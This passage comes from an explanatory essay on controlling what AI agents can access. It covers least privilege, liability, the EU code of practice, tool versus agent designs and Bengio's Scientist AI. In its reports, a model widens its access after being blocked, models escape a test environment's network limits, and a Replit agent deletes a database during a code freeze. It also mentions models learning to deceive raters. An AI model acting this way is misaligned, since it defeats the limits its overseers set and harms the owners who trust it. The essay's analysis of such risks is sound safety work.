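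Anthropic could have withheld access to anything important, but it granted the model a great deal because a model that can't access the code is little use to programmers. The company also reports that during training the model sometimes widened its access within its computing environment after being blocked. Anthropic saw no sign of hidden goals, and the actions seemed aimed at finishing the task. It made this assessment of its own product before the incidents of summer 2026 came to light.

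OpenAI deactivated its research prototype after the Hugging Face break-in, cutting off all of the model's access at once. But the company still has to decide what its next model may reach.

### Granting only what the task needs

Stix and colleagues define affordances and permissions as part of a scheme for deciding what an AI system can reach. They designed it for people who must decide before researchers agree on which skills are dangerous. Nobody has settled how good at deception or hacking a model must be before people could lose control of it, but anyone can list what a system is connected to.

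The scheme starts with the deployment context, meaning the setting and the job the AI system does there. One system might transcribe old documents in a military archive while another helps to select targets. Both are in the military, but a mistake by the second could kill people. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and spread before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself. They would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

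For every other use, they recommend asking whether the task requires each affordance and what else the system could do with it. Permissions should then follow the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a person or program should get only the access its task requires.

Under least privilege, the office assistant's owner would let it read the customer-service folder but not the managers' correspondence, and pay only accounts that an employee had already confirmed. She would also limit total payments each month, in addition to the limit on each payment. The assistant would still do most of its work with these restrictions. If the monthly limit were $2,000, the bank would refuse to pay the fifth false invoice for $480, and the loss that month would stop at $1,920, however many more the fraudster sent.

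Limiting an agent to the access its task needs is harder when nobody can say in advance what that is. An agent that pays invoices needs only a few things, but one investigating why sales fell last spring might need the accounts, the customer records, the staff calendar and the web, and its owner can't tell which until the agent has looked. General-purpose tools such as browsers make this worse because, as Stein points out, users will find it arduous to review every risky step.

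A narrow permission can also allow more than it appears to. OpenAI's test environment had network access only for installing software packages, but the models still reached the open internet. The principle of least privilege would have given little reason to remove that access, since the task required it. Least privilege reduces the number of routes a system could misuse, but whoever grants the remaining ones still has to trust that they lead only where they are supposed to.

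Few companies document how they apply limits like these. According to Staufer and colleagues, the makers of nine of the 30 agents describe no safeguards against harmful actions. The makers of seven of the 13 products for building business agents offer safeguards that customers can set up, but don't mention isolating the agent from other systems. Some of these companies may have unpublished protections, since the researchers used only public information and only four developers sent substantive comments. But customers often have to set the limits themselves, and they have the same public information.

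### Will firms keep access narrow?

Stix and colleagues doubt that restraint will last. Every limit on an AI system also makes it less useful, and owners lose more by restricting a better system. Even if companies and governments are careful at first, the researchers expect profit and competition to push them to grant more affordances and permissions in more sensitive places. They think this will probably lead to what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and skill to cause a disaster as soon as something goes wrong.

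But firms also have good reasons to limit their agents. An agent that makes mistakes costs its owner money, and the owner may have to compensate anyone it harms. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can keep power from growing as fast as capability. A survey of practitioners that Stein cites offers some support for that view, with 68% saying they typically let an agent take no more than ten steps before a person intervened. That limit would prevent a long-running attack, but it would not have prevented the office assistant from sending a customer the wrong thread, which took only a search and a reply.

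Unreliability holds back an AI system's access only until models improve, and the remaining failures then happen with nobody checking. Suppose the owner saves $2 on each invoice by letting the assistant pay it without a human check, and a wrong payment costs her $5,000. If one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, mistakes cost an average of $5 per invoice, so she should keep the check. If a better model makes one mistake in 10,000, the average falls to 50 cents, so she should drop it.

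Liability could limit access for longer, because a court can award damages however rare the mistake was. But it only makes a firm careful about losses it expects to pay for. The owner bears the cost if her agent makes a wrong payment. If it attacked a stranger's computer, she might never pay anything, because the victim might not trace the attack or a court might blame the company that sold the agent. A firm also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a small chance of an enormous loss. Unreliability and liability therefore give us good reason to expect care over everyday mistakes, but much less reason to expect it over catastrophes.

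Stix and colleagues go further and argue that once society reaches the state of vulnerability, it will very probably face a serious loss of control at some point, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. Whether that follows depends on how the risk changes over time. With an independent 1% chance of disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is

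1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If the yearly chance of disaster starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance over all future years stays below 2%. Disaster is therefore bound to happen eventually only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink too quickly, and the researchers don't estimate that risk. They accept that several layers of safeguards might hold off disaster indefinitely. Their prediction that access will widen seems much better supported than their prediction of eventual disaster.

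### Affordances in law

Some rules now refer to access directly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code lists affordances, such as access to tools, computing power and physical systems, as a source of risk alongside capabilities and propensities. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider what a model can reach as well as its knowledge and skills.

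The code contains less about small-scale access. It defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this definition covers the Replit agent that deleted a database during a code freeze. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters can't have meant this, because the code deals with systemic risks, which have a significant effect on the European market and can spread widely. On their reading, the definition doesn't cover cases where a firm gives an agent too much access to the firm's own records.

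The code also addresses the companies that provide models, but firms and users further down the chain grant much of the access. A developer can estimate what customers will connect and can refuse to serve some of them, but it can't list every connection they will make. Goemans and colleagues therefore want governments to supplement rules for models with rules for the systems built on them, the companies involved, the tasks people delegate to agents and the cloud services that run those agents. They admit that some of these rules may be impractical.

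### Systems that only answer questions

If people can't be relied on to keep access narrow, developers could try to build a system that doesn't act at all. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something like this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. He distinguished tools from agents, using "tool" to mean a whole AI system rather than a function that an agent calls. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows a person what it found, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route far better than most people can but leaves the driving to them.

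The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would also build agents, which act on their own. He argued that businesses will prefer agents because a system that has to wait for a person to approve each step is slower and more expensive. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can decide what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that passively receives data. If he is right, a developer who insists on a tool will get somewhat worse answers as well as a less convenient system.

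Events since then support Gwern's economic argument. Companies sell agents in large numbers, and the tools people download most are the ones that change something. His claim about intelligence also has some support, since developers now train leading models by letting them attempt long tasks and rewarding success. But even if people choose agents, that doesn't show that tools would be useless or unsafe. Google Maps, for example, is still useful even though it doesn't drive the car.

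Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, budget and time. A company that wanted a bridge might use one service to survey the site, another to propose designs and a third to look for weaknesses in them. Together, such services could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could, including improving AI, without any one of them pursuing a long-term goal. Drexler did not think this removed the danger, because people could misuse the services or build an agent out of them.

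Stein's data offer mixed support for Drexler's account. About 86% of published tools have a narrow purpose, as the account would suggest, but general-purpose tools already receive about half of the downloads. The narrow tools are also mostly there for agents to combine, and those agents are often general-purpose.

Bengio has proposed a more thorough separation. In his FAQ, Bengio suggests a system whose only aim is to understand the world and answer questions. Given a question and the available data, it would estimate

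P(answer | question, data),

the probability that each possible answer is true. It would have no goals in the world and would gain nothing by steering its users. Many current language models, by contrast, have learned partly from people's ratings of their answers. Bengio warns that this rewards pleasing or convincing the raters, even by deceiving them. He is fairly confident that a very capable system without goals would be safe and useful, but says that nobody yet knows how to build one reliably.

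In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and co-authors developed the idea into a research plan for what they call Scientist AI. One part of the system would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track how uncertain they are. People could use the system for research, or ask it how likely another system's planned action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. Honest answers could still affect events, since a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on it, but the system would not choose its answers to cause those effects.

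Building an AI system without goals removes the danger from the system's own aims, but it does much less about the aims of the people who use it. Bengio himself points out that somebody could easily write a wrapper, a program that turns the question-answering system into an agent. The wrapper would ask which action would best serve some goal, carry out the answer, describe the result and ask again. Auto-GPT, a program from 2023, did this with ChatGPT. Karnofsky's tool and agent differ only in whether software displays the plan or executes it, and a competent programmer could change one into the other in an afternoon. Whether such a system acts therefore depends on who has access to it, because anyone who can send it questions and run its answers can turn it into an agent.

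A developer could refuse to let outsiders send questions to its AI system. Bengio considers isolating a system from every network one of several possible precautions. Isolation still leaves the operators open to the system's influence. It also requires the developer to keep the code and weights from leaking or being stolen, because anyone who obtained a copy could connect it to any network. Isolation conflicts with companies' usual incentive to earn money by giving as many people as possible access to their systems. It would also have to apply to everyone with a comparable model, including people who mean harm, so Bengio thinks it would need strong public policy, some of it international.
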